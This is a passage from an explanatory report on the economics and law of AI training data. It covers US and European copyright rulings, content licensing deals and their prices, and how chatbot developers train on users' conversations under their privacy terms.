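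Alsup had rejected this theory, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write would create competing authors. Chhabria thought this was a poor comparison because no schoolchild can flood a market. If other courts accept the dilution theory, a developer's legal risk will depend partly on what its model is used for. Training a model on romance novels would be riskier if the model writes romance novels than if it answers tax questions. Copyright owners would still need evidence of lost sales, which is expensive to gather.

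The two judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup analysed the pirated library as a separate use, while Chhabria judged Meta's downloads in light of their ultimate purpose, training. The law professor Matthew Sag supports Chhabria's approach in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), addressed to the New York court hearing the OpenAI cases. He argues that getting books from disreputable sources bears on market harm and isn't a separate use. If that view prevails, the theory behind the $1.5 billion settlement will be much weaker.

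The third case concerns an older kind of AI, a search engine that Ross Intelligence built to answer lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for it, each with a legal question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered the question. The contractor took many of the questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' research service. The trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 of the headnotes. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, he decided the first and fourth fair use factors for Thomson Reuters and the other two for Ross.

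On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the result, in the first US appellate decision on AI training. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. Ross's users never saw the headnotes, but Ross and Westlaw both used them to help people find law. The court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Ross had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but it could have written its questions from about ten million opinions that were free to use. It copied because that was quicker, and the court held that "ease is not a justification for copying".

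In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that Ross's product "was not a generative AI", since it returned existing text and created no new expression. She called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The decision therefore leaves open whether a chatbot's developer can rely on fair use. It also does not bind courts in New York or California, where most of the large cases are.

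People on both sides still expect the Thomson Reuters v. ROSS ruling to matter. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026) that generative AI companies should be worried. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), from Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour broad access to knowledge, calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The ruling looks most relevant to companies that train a product to replace the source of its data. A general chatbot has many other uses, but the case against it is stronger where it does the same job as the work it learned from, such as when it summarises today's news.

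### The OpenAI cases in New York

The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen such cases before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, as *In re OpenAI*. In September 2026 both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reported on 11 November that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outsiders and had not yet ruled.

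Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. Infringing all of them would cost $8.1 billion at the statutory minimum, or about $34 billion at the price per book in *Bartz*. Even a 10% chance of the $34 billion outcome has an expected cost of $3.4 billion.

OpenAI disputes n and d as well as p. It contests the ownership and registration of millions of articles and says that damages should not be counted per article, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks copyright filings. The Copyright Act treats all parts of a compilation as one work. If a newspaper issue with 100 articles counted as a compilation, damages for that issue would fall by 99%.

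OpenAI argues that training on articles is transformative and that the publishers confuse it with ChatGPT's separate browsing feature, which looks up current news. Its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of articles in a sample of 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. At that rate, a billion conversations would produce about 1,200. OpenAI also says it used Common Crawl's archive, filtered out the publishers' domains with a blocklist and did not bypass paywalls.

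The publishers answer that training and browsing serve the articles' original purpose of bringing news to readers. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their brief, in which they say the companies had no justification for copying whole articles, since the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news content to generalise. That argument resembles the Third Circuit's point about ease. It also puts developers in a difficult position, because claiming to have plenty of other text undermines their reason for copying the articles, and claiming to need the articles concedes their value.

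OpenAI and Microsoft also argue that publishers gave implied permission by putting articles online. The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing. Terms of use and robots.txt entries may therefore help a copyright owner in court even when crawlers ignore them, because they make it harder to claim that the owner agreed.

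A ruling could also treat training differently from retrieval, in which a chatbot fetches pages and bases its answer on them. Rijo reports that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training is likely fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers likely is not. Under such a ruling, developers would pay publishers for current articles but not for old ones used in training.

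### The US government's brief and the dispute over licensing

The US Department of Justice entered the case on 1 September 2026 and urged the court to hold that training is fair use. Its lawyers wrote that requiring paid licences would "put U.S. AI companies at a competitive disadvantage" (Albanese, 2026, *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*). They also called the market dilution theory "deeply flawed" because it counts harm from works that don't infringe copyright (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026, *United States files Statement of Interest in OpenAI lawsuits*). Sag mostly agrees with the government. He notes in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that its lawyers distinguish training from outputs that may infringe, so a company could win on training and still be liable for its chatbot's outputs.

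The government's view does not bind Stein. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to give the Justice Department's fair-use statement* (2026) reports that the publishers asked him to give it no weight, saying it ignored the evidence in the case and the Copyright Office. In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office took dilution seriously and said that unlicensed copying is harder to defend where developers could have bought a licence.

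Publishers say they can already sell such licences, and OpenAI has signed deals with news companies. Sag's brief, which supports neither side, calls content licensing at internet scale impossible. Some arithmetic supports that. A training set of 31 trillion words, at 1,000 words per page, contains 31 billion pages. If the administrative cost of finding and paying each page's owner were one dollar, the total would be $31 billion, before any payments to the owners. But a few thousand publishers own much of the most useful text, and a developer can negotiate with them. Developers can therefore realistically license large archives, but not the millions of small sites that make up the rest of the web.

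Sag also objects that existing deals prove little, since companies may sign them to get access to text or to avoid a lawsuit. The argument from lost fees can also be circular, because owners lose licensing fees only if developers need a licence, which is what the court has to decide. Both Alsup and Chhabria rejected lost licensing fees as a harm for this reason.

Stein works under different precedents. In 1994 the appeals court above him ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles, partly because publishers had set up a centre that sold permission to copy. In 2006 the same court held that owners cannot claim lost fees for a transformative use. The publishers' licensing argument therefore depends heavily on the first factor, because a market for licences may not help them much if Stein finds training highly transformative.

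### Claims that do not rest on copyright

A website often does not own the text it hosts. Reddit's users keep the copyright in their posts and give the company a licence, so Reddit cannot easily sue for infringement. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, claiming that Anthropic had broken Reddit's user agreement, enriched itself unfairly and burdened Reddit's servers. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's crawlers had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them from doing so.

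Such claims avoid the fair use defence but can fail for other reasons. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Meta's terms did not bar the data company Bright Data from collecting public pages without logging in. The same year, Alsup dismissed similar claims by X, formerly Twitter, partly because a website cannot use state law to create its own version of copyright. These rulings give sites a reason to put text behind a login, where visitors must accept the terms before reading.

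The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it a separate offence to break technical locks on copyrighted works. Statutory damages are $200 to $2,500 per act, so a scraper that makes millions of requests could owe a great deal. In October 2025 Reddit sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms in New York under this law, alleging that the scrapers got past Google's defences to take Reddit posts from search results. Reddit said it had planted a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours.

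The law against circumvention protects only measures that control access. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim that OpenAI had circumvented such a measure by ignoring robots.txt, because compliance with the file is voluntary. Blocking crawlers or requiring a login offers better legal protection.

None of these claims depends on what the people who wrote the posts want. Reddit licenses its users' writing to other AI companies, so a victory for Reddit would mainly protect its right to sell access.

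### The European opt-out

A 2019 European Union directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has opted out by expressly reserving their rights. Online, owners should do this in a form that software can read. The opt-out does not apply to research organisations and cultural institutions that mine texts for scientific research.

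Courts are still working out what counts as a valid refusal. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had copied one of his pictures while building a public dataset. The written terms of the site hosting the picture forbade automated copying. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeals court ruled for LAION, partly because the terms were not machine-readable by the standards of 2021, when LAION made the copy. As software gets better at reading ordinary language, the same terms might count as a valid refusal.

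Two other European courts have disagreed about whether a model contains copies of its training data. On 4 November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because it did not store them. A week later a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT could reproduce from simple prompts. The court held that memorisation, in which a model stores text closely enough to reproduce it, is copying that the text-mining exception does not cover. Developers subject to that rule have a reason to remove duplicates from their training data and to block outputs that match known works.

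Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it could not show that Stability trained the model in Britain. A developer can often avoid strict copyright law by training in another country. Under Recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, companies selling general-purpose models in Europe should respect European opt-outs wherever they train. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, notes that the recital's drafters wanted to prevent the situation the US brief would create, in which American law lets developers ignore those opt-outs.

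### What each outcome would do to incentives

A broad fair use win for OpenAI would bring the expected cost of copying public text close to zero. Publishers could still charge for access to new articles and paywalled archives, but permission to copy would be worth little. More of them would probably block scrapers and require logins. Developers would also have less reason to seek out private data, because public text would be cheaper.

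If AI developers lose in court, the outcome would favour those that own data, such as Google and Meta, and those rich enough to license it or pay damages. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion and remains a leading lab. Ross closed in 2021, five years before the appeal was decided, and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. CCIA warns that licensing fees could delay or restrict AI development, and small developers would be affected most. A loss would also make material that no publisher can sue over more valuable, including users' conversations and text written by other models, although using conversations may raise privacy law issues.

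Liability for how a company acquired its data has a narrower effect. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, lawful copies of all 482,000 books in the settlement would have cost $9.6 million, less than 1% of what Anthropic paid. Any developer that expects courts to follow *Bartz* therefore has a strong financial reason to buy its books.

But the buyer does not need the author's consent. Under US law, someone who owns a printed book can resell it or cut it up, and the author earns nothing from a second-hand sale. An author who objects to AI training cannot stop an AI company from buying a used copy of a novel, and under Alsup's ruling the company may then scan it and train on it. The European opt-out would let the author refuse even if the company had bought the book.

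## Licensing deals and what they pay for

A developer can also pay the data's owner for a licence. In the rule V > P + K + X, a licence raises the price P and lowers the legal risk X. It can also give access to material that a crawler cannot reach, such as paywalled articles or a live feed of new posts.

Most licences are private. Rob Kelly, who writes the newsletter Media and the Machine, had logged 99 public deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). In the newsletter's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), Kelly repeats a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. The known prices may therefore not be representative of the rest of the market.

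### The terms of a licence

A licence first defines which content it covers. In 2024 News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, gave OpenAI new and archived articles for training and for answering users' questions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *OpenAI to start using news content from News Corp*. The deal excluded HarperCollins, News Corp's book publisher, and Factiva, a database of articles from some 30,000 sources, as Kelly notes in Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements*. The New York Times kept its product-review site, Wirecutter, out of a 2025 deal with Amazon, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon*.

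The contract also sets out what the buyer may do with the content. Training rights let the buyer use it to train a model, while display rights let a chatbot show summaries, quotes and links. The Washington Post's 2025 deal with OpenAI covers display, and Digiday points out that it does not mention training. When a licence ends, a chatbot can stop fetching a newspaper's articles, but a model already trained on them retains what it learned.

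*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) collects the reported terms of 24 deals. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas both work for Open Data Labs, a company in the data market, so they have an interest in data being seen as valuable. The table combines some of their entries with the Washington Post deal and News Corp's later deal with Meta. Roush (2026) quotes the terms of the Meta deal from The Wall Street Journal.

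| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Permitted uses |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI, 2024 | Over $250 million for five years, partly in credits | Training and answers |
| Reddit and Google, 2024 | About $60 million a year | Training and search |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft, 2024 | $5,000 per book | Training, with limits on verbatim output |
| The Washington Post and OpenAI, 2025 | Undisclosed | Summaries, quotes and links in ChatGPT |
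| The New York Times and Amazon, 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Training and summaries in Alexa |
| News Corp and Meta, 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | Training on archives, answers from new articles |

Kelly found licences with terms of two to six years, and some one-time sales. The academic publisher Wiley received $23 million for a single delivery of older books for training. Most licences are non-exclusive, because a seller can deliver the same archive to several buyers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list News Corp's deal with OpenAI as exclusive, but News Corp still sold to Meta two years later. Both companies confirmed the Meta deal to TheWrap for *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*.

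Payment usually combines a fixed fee with one that depends on use. The magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith, now People Inc., gets at least $16 million a year from OpenAI, and more if its content does well. The Associated Press can reportedly renegotiate its deal if another publisher gets better terms from OpenAI.

OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for OpenAI's own technology (The Japan Times, 2024). If a dollar's worth of credits costs OpenAI less than a dollar to provide, the deal costs OpenAI less than the headline price. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas add that credits tie the seller to the buyer. A newsroom that builds its tools on OpenAI's models will find it expensive to switch.

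### The move from archives to live news

The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By Kelly's count, training is now the emphasis in 40 to 50% of deals. Deals for live access or attribution rose from 2 in 2023 to 18 in 2025, and Kelly projected 34 for 2026.

The deals of late 2026 mostly fit this pattern. On 30 November Apple announced that its assistant, Siri AI, would use reporting from more than 20 news organisations in its answers (Scire 2026, *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*). According to The Information's *Apple Pays Publishers From a Revenue Pool*, Apple divides a fixed sum among the publishers according to how much it uses their content. The fixed sum caps Apple's cost, and a publisher can earn less simply because Siri used its competitors more.

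Anthropic had long relied on fair use and signed no public news deals. Ehsan (2026) reports in *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* that it has now paid the Associated Press. The licence let Claude show live US midterm results on election night, according to *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Some publishers had blocked Anthropic's crawler to push it into negotiating, and Claude was struggling with questions about current events.

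Other buyers still want training data. Google's October 2026 deal with CNN includes it (Keys, 2026, *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*). Meta signed deals with seven publishers in December 2025 and has since added Condé Nast (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). A People Inc. executive called the company's contract with Meta an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal", so Meta pays the same however much content it uses.

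The growth in news licensing is weak evidence that training text is scarce. A developer needs to copy an archive only once, but a chatbot keeps needing new information, such as election results, that older text can't supply. Kelly thinks people who say models have run out of content are mistaken, even though Kelly's newsletter depends on interest in licensing.

Reddit shows how uncertain this income is. Kelly puts the length of its 2024 deal with Google at two and a half years. On 31 July 2026 Reddit's shares fell 21% after it failed to announce any new data licences, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). Yet at $60 million a year, the Google deal would bring in $15 million a quarter, about 2% of Reddit's latest quarterly revenue of $805 million, so investors were reacting to what they hoped the data would earn later. Reddit now wants AI companies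 to name it as a source in chatbot answers and send it visitors, as well as pay. It also plans to close its old public data interface in March 2027 while keeping existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Developers without a licence will then have fewer ways to get its posts.

### How buyers and sellers set prices

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe six ways in which developers obtain data, including two in which no money changes hands:

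| Mechanism | What the buyer gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Per-unit pricing | A number of separate works | $5,000 a book, €0.30–2 a music track, $1–4 a minute of video |
| Aggregate licensing | Access to an archive or feed for a fixed time | Reddit and Google |
| Service-based pricing | Labelling, cleaning or checking of existing data | Scale AI |
| Commissioning | New data made to order | Mercor, which hires experts by the hour |
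| Open commons | Data that anyone may download free | Common Crawl |
| Implicit exchange | Rights that users grant in return for a free or cheap service | Social platforms and chatbots |

Free collections limit what sellers can charge for existing data, but developers spend heavily on commissioned data, which has no free substitute. Mercor, which supplies such data, had revenue running at about $450 million a year in 2025, nine times the yearly value of News Corp's deal with OpenAI.

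### Why nobody licenses the bulk of pretraining data

HarperCollins charged $5,000 for a book. If the book has 130,000 tokens, that is about 4 cents per token, or about $38 billion per trillion tokens. At this price, the text for the compute-optimal run described earlier, with 5×10^26 operations and 41 trillion tokens, would cost about $1.6 trillion. The computing would cost about $700 million, if a chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour.

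The scaling law gives a rough idea of what a lab short of text should pay for more. Suppose the lab trains a model ten times larger on the same 41 trillion tokens, at a computing cost of about $7 billion. By the earlier calculation, 1% more text would then help as much as 2.2% more parameters. Those parameters would add about $150 million to the computing bill, while processing the extra text would add about $70 million. The lab should therefore pay at most about $80 million for the text, or 0.02 cents for each of the 410 billion extra tokens. HarperCollins' price is nearly 200 times as high. Even for a model a hundred times larger, the same calculation gives only about 0.7 cents per token.

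These estimates treat all text as equally useful, though a good book may well teach a model more than an average web page. To justify a licence, the book would have to be many times as useful, and the lab can also train again on text it already has. So a licence makes sense mainly for content that offers something besides quantity.

Some deals pay for fresh news, and others for records of how people work. Jules Roscoe described an offer of the second kind in *An AI Company Wanted to Buy My Reporting Notes*, published in Columbia Journalism Review in October 2026. It came from Handshake, a job-search platform that also supplies AI labs with data and contractors. Handshake offered $1,000 for the documents behind one news story, including the pitch, notes, interview transcripts, drafts and editor's changes. It wanted at least 50 documents per story, so it was offering at most $20 each. Handshake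 was less interested in the published article, which a crawler might have collected for free, than in how the reporter had produced it.

A licence can also protect a developer from a lawsuit, so it may be worth buying even when the developer already has every article. Publishers encourage developers to buy licences by suing some companies and licensing to others. Axios reported in 2025 that The Atlantic, Condé Nast and Politico had commercial deals with OpenAI (Politico's was through its parent company) and were suing Cohere, a smaller competitor of OpenAI. The $1.5 billion *Bartz* settlement gave developers another reason to take the threat of a lawsuit seriously.

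### Obstacles to a market in data

A buyer who inspects a full dataset can copy it, so the seller has a reason to show only a sample. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this the verification paradox, and it can drive good data out of the market. Suppose one archive is worth $10 million and another $2 million, but a buyer can't tell them apart and offers $6 million for either. The owner of the better archive refuses, and the buyer overpays for the worse one.

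A buyer also cannot determine who holds the rights to an archive by inspecting it. A newspaper's archive may contain agency photographs and freelancers' articles that the newspaper had permission to print but not to resell. The buyer may discover this only when someone sues, so it pays less for archives with unclear rights or avoids them.

The same data is worth different amounts to different buyers. If a lab already has 90% of an archive from Common Crawl, a licence adds only the remaining tenth to its training set, although it may reduce legal risk. A new lab would gain the whole archive. An archive may also lose value to one lab when a competitor gets access to it.

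Buyers and sellers of data currently negotiate almost every deal separately. Grain was once similarly difficult to trade because every farmer's harvest was different, but standard grades eventually let merchants trade it without inspecting each load. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas think data could develop comparable standards. A grade for data would have to measure how much a dataset improves a particular model, and nobody can work this out cheaply for one source among millions.

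The newer marketplaces rely on usage in answers, which is easier to count. *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026) describes a scheme that considers whether a product retrieved, displayed or credited a publisher's content. Microsoft also runs a marketplace, which an Associated Press executive told Digiday was still experimental. *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (Brookings, 2026) warns that the prices and intermediaries' fees in these early deals will be hard to change once they become normal.

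### Whether a licence amounts to consent

A licence shows that the rights holder has agreed, but the rights holder is often not the person who wrote the text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas report that 7 of the 24 deals they examined pay the original creators, and the other 17 reward only intermediaries.

The paper's own list of 24 deals does not quite support the second figure. Eight are marked as paying creators, including the *Bartz* settlement, nine as not paying them, and seven as unclear, partial, variable or not applicable. Some of the 24, such as Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica, are not data licences. The sample shows that many large deals pay creators nothing, but it is too small and mixed to show what share of the market does so.

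The significance of the missing payments also varies by deal. News Corp's staff journalists work for a salary, and their employer usually owns the copyright in their articles. Reddit's users receive no salary, and many accepted Reddit's terms years before anyone trained a chatbot on their posts. People quoted in a reporter's interview transcripts may have agreed only to the interview.

Some deals treat creators better. HarperCollins asked authors to opt in and splits its $5,000 equally with the author. Journalists at Le Monde won 25% of its AI licensing revenue through their union. Most individuals have no such bargaining power, and a lab has little reason to negotiate over a few thousand words. The AI company ProRata promises publishers half its revenue, but as far as Kelly knew in September 2026, it had not yet paid them.

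*Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026) reports that when the UK government consulted the public on AI and copyright, 88% of the 10,112 responses on its website were in favour of requiring developers to have a licence in all cases. Only 3% were in favour of the government's preferred system, in which copyright owners would have to opt out. These figures do not measure public opinion, because people with strong views are the most likely to answer a consultation. A licensing rule would also help only those who still control their rights, so a writer who has signed them over to a publisher would have no more say than before.

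### Models trained only on licensed work

A developer can avoid unlicensed material. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes planned music services whose models will train only on authorised songs from major publishers' catalogues. This approach suits music generators because a few companies control large catalogues and can license them together, whereas no small group of companies controls most of the web's text.

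The best evidence on quality comes from openly licensed works, which anyone can reuse free. In 2025 Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues trained two language models with 7 billion parameters on the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar computing power. A small model can therefore do without unlicensed text with little loss of quality. But the Llama models dated from 2023, and the larger of the two new runs used 2 trillion tokens, about a twentieth of the compute-optimal run above. The experiment does not show that a frontier lab could find enough permitted text.

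Image generators have produced similar results. In 2023 Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues trained one on photographs with Creative Commons licences, and people rated its pictures about as highly as those of Stable Diffusion 2, which was trained on a much larger scraped collection. The photographs lacked usable captions, so the researchers had another model write them. That model had been trained partly on scraped images, so the new generator still depended indirectly on unlicensed work.

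Adobe trained its image generator, Firefly, mainly on its own stock library and advertised it as commercially safe. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the training images were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, a company that had trained on scraped art. Contributors had uploaded these images to Adobe's library. Adobe relied on its existing agreements with contributors to train on their work and did not let them opt out, though it later paid them a bonus.

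## Training on users' conversations

A chatbot's users also supply its developer with a large body of human writing that it doesn't have to crawl or buy. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) reports about 18 billion messages a week on ChatGPT's consumer plans by July 2025. If the average message has 50 tokens, users write about 47 trillion tokens a year, more than the 41 trillion in the compute-optimal run described earlier. Many of these messages are short and similar, so a token of chat probably teaches a model less than a token from a good book. But the price P is close to zero, and users have usually accepted terms that allow training, which keeps the legal risk X low.

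### What a conversation records

Unlike a web page, which usually shows finished work, a conversation with a chatbot shows what someone wanted, how they put it before they knew the right terms, and what they disliked about the answer. If a user replies "no, I meant last year's figures", the developer learns which reading of the question was right and can train on the original request paired with the answer that finally satisfied the user. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives the developer a rating it would otherwise have to pay for, although users also tend to reward flattery. The chatbot's replies add little human knowledge because a model wrote them.

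Coding sessions record more than conversation. On 25 March 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary that hosts programmers' code, announced that it would train on individual users' sessions with its Copilot assistant from 24 April unless they opted out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). The data includes the suggestions a programmer accepted or changed, the code around the cursor, file names and how the programmer moved through the project. GitHub says it does not take code from private projects "at rest", but it may train on private code that Copilot processes while the programmer is working.

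GitHub had already trained on Microsoft employees' sessions, and it reports that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. This is weak evidence about the size of the gain, because GitHub gave no figures and was trying to persuade users to leave the setting on.

When the assistant is an agent, it can spend hours editing files and running tests, with the user stepping in when something goes wrong. The session log is the kind of step-by-step record that most work lacks. If the project has automatic tests, a lab can also turn the session into a task for reinforcement learning.

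### One chat from the settings screen to training

Suppose a woman uploads her brother's hospital letter to a chatbot and asks what the diagnosis means.

A user's settings determine whether the developer may train on her chats. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that ChatGPT trains on conversations unless the user opts out, and that opting out covers only new conversations. If she opts out a week after a chat, she also has to delete that chat to keep it out of future training.

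The developer then stores the conversation. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI removes it from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep the chat for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified it and separated it from the user's account. The legal exception affected a great many people from May to late September 2025, because a judge in the New York copyright case had ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted.

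Before training, software may remove identifying details. Microsoft says it strips names, phone numbers, addresses and sensitive personal data from conversations with its Copilot chatbot, and blurs faces in images. OpenAI says only that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. If a woman chats about her brother, removing his name may not be enough to hide his identity if the chat also mentions his age, his village and his job as its only pharmacist. De-identification can also reduce her control over the chat, since OpenAI's promise to delete chats does not cover those it has already separated from an account.

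People may also read users' chats. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers check a sample of conversations with its Gemini chatbot and write better answers for the model to learn from. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes the originals. It disconnects chats from users' accounts before sending them to outside reviewers, but this doesn't remove personal details that users typed. In 2025, contractors who reviewed chats for Meta told Business Insider that they routinely saw identifying details, and the publication's reporters identified at least one person from the material.

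Deleting a conversation after a model has trained on it only keeps it out of later training runs. The conversation has already slightly changed a very large number of the model's parameters, and there is no simple way to reverse those changes. The developer could retrain the model without the conversation, but the computing alone would cost about $700 million for a run of the size discussed above.

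### The Stanford study of six developers

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025) examines the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford researchers collected 28 documents by starting from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening an account with each chatbot to find the documents that new users see. They sorted the documents' provisions by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law, and a second person checked each coder's work.

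King and colleagues concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weaker for Amazon, whose written policies did not mention AI training. The researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might keep users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their table lists Amazon's practice as "Not Specified". Anthropic is on the list only because of a change it announced after May. The study describes what companies allow themselves to do, so it can't show how many chats are used in training.

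Even researchers struggled to find the companies' rules, and OpenAI had spread its own over at least six documents. King and colleagues contradict themselves about Google, writing in the text of their paper that it offered no clear way to opt out and in a table that it did. Microsoft excluded users under 18 from training, and Google trained on the chats of those aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted users from age 13 without explaining whether they treated teenagers' chats differently, so King and colleagues think these companies probably trained on them.

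### Anthropic's change of August 2025

Anthropic previously trained on consumers' chats only if they explicitly agreed. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) announced that new users would choose a training setting when they signed up and existing users would see a pop-up. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code sessions on those accounts. Anthropic later moved the effective date from 28 September to 8 October. After that, anyone who hadn't chosen a setting had to do so to keep using Claude.

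If users allow training, Anthropic keeps their data for five years instead of 30 days, so a chat could contribute to several generations of models. The 30-day limit still applies to users who refuse, except that Anthropic keeps any feedback they submit for five years. With permission, it trains only on new chats and old ones that users resume, and it excludes deleted chats from future training. The company said the data would improve Claude's coding, reasoning and safety.

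Business, government and education customers were exempt, as were developers who connect their own software to Claude.

Anthropic required users to choose whether to allow training on their conversations, which does more to seek consent than leaving a switch on in a settings menu. But TechCrunch reported that the pop-up had a large "Accept" button above a much smaller training switch that was already on. Users who clicked "Accept" without reading the rest agreed to five years of storage.

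### Current terms

The table summarises the rules for personal accounts. Microsoft released a new Copilot app on 18 August 2026 with its own privacy documents, so the last row applies only to people who still use the older version.

| Developer | Does it train on chats? | How long it keeps them | What the user can't undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | If the training setting is on | Five years, or 30 days if the user refuses | Training that has already happened |
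| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | No fixed limit; up to 30 days after deletion | De-identified copies can remain |
| Google | Yes, while "Keep Activity" is on | 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the setting is off | Reviewed chats remain for up to three years |
| Meta | Yes | No fixed limit | Training that has already happened |
| Microsoft | Yes, unless the user opts out | 18 months by default | An opt-out does not cover past chats |

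Google can still use people's chats when its Keep Activity setting is off. If a user sends feedback on an answer, Google can train on that feedback and the last 24 hours of chats. It can also turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

Meta's page on its training data says the company trains on people's interactions with its AI features, which may include names. The page doesn't mention an opt-out. Axios' *Meta's AI feasts on user data* (2024) reported that only users in Brazil and Europe could refuse. Elsewhere, people could delete their AI conversations, and Meta said it would leave deleted content out of future training.

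Microsoft has loosened its terms. In an earlier Australian version of its Copilot FAQ, it promised never to train on the contents of uploaded files, and King and colleagues found the same exclusion in May 2025. The later version lists uploaded files among the training data. The opt-out applied to past conversations in the earlier FAQ but covers only future ones in the later version. Microsoft can still use chats for advertising or general product improvements after a user turns training off.

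### Defaults and people who never agreed

Most people keep the default settings, so the developer's choice of default largely determines how many chats it can train on. Most artists on Squarespace had not turned on its option to block AI crawlers, although nearly all the artists surveyed wanted a way to block them. King and colleagues also criticise the label on OpenAI's setting, "Improve the model for everyone", which they think is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing.

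Even a user who reads every document can't judge the risk well. She can't know what a future model will repeat or infer from her chat, and the developer can't easily measure how much one conversation changed the model.

Her brother has even less say, because he may never have used the chatbot and has no account from which to delete the letter. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) reports that Facebook's December 2025 policy also covers what other people tell Meta's AI about a user. Someone who is careful about their own chats can still end up in training data through relatives, colleagues or friends.

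### How one person's data lowers the price of another's

*Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) presents an economic model of this problem. A company wants to estimate something about each person, such as a preference or a future action, and each person's data is a noisy measurement of it. If two people are alike, data about one also improves the company's estimate of the other.

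The model measures privacy loss as "leaked information", the reduction in the company's average squared error. On a scale where 0 means the company has learned nothing and 1 means it knows the characteristic exactly, let ℓ be the information about a person that has already leaked from other people's data. If the person values complete privacy at v, and the noise is as large as the variation between people, the lowest price they will accept for their own data is

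p = v × (1 − ℓ)² / (2 − ℓ)

The price falls as ℓ rises, because there is less left to protect.

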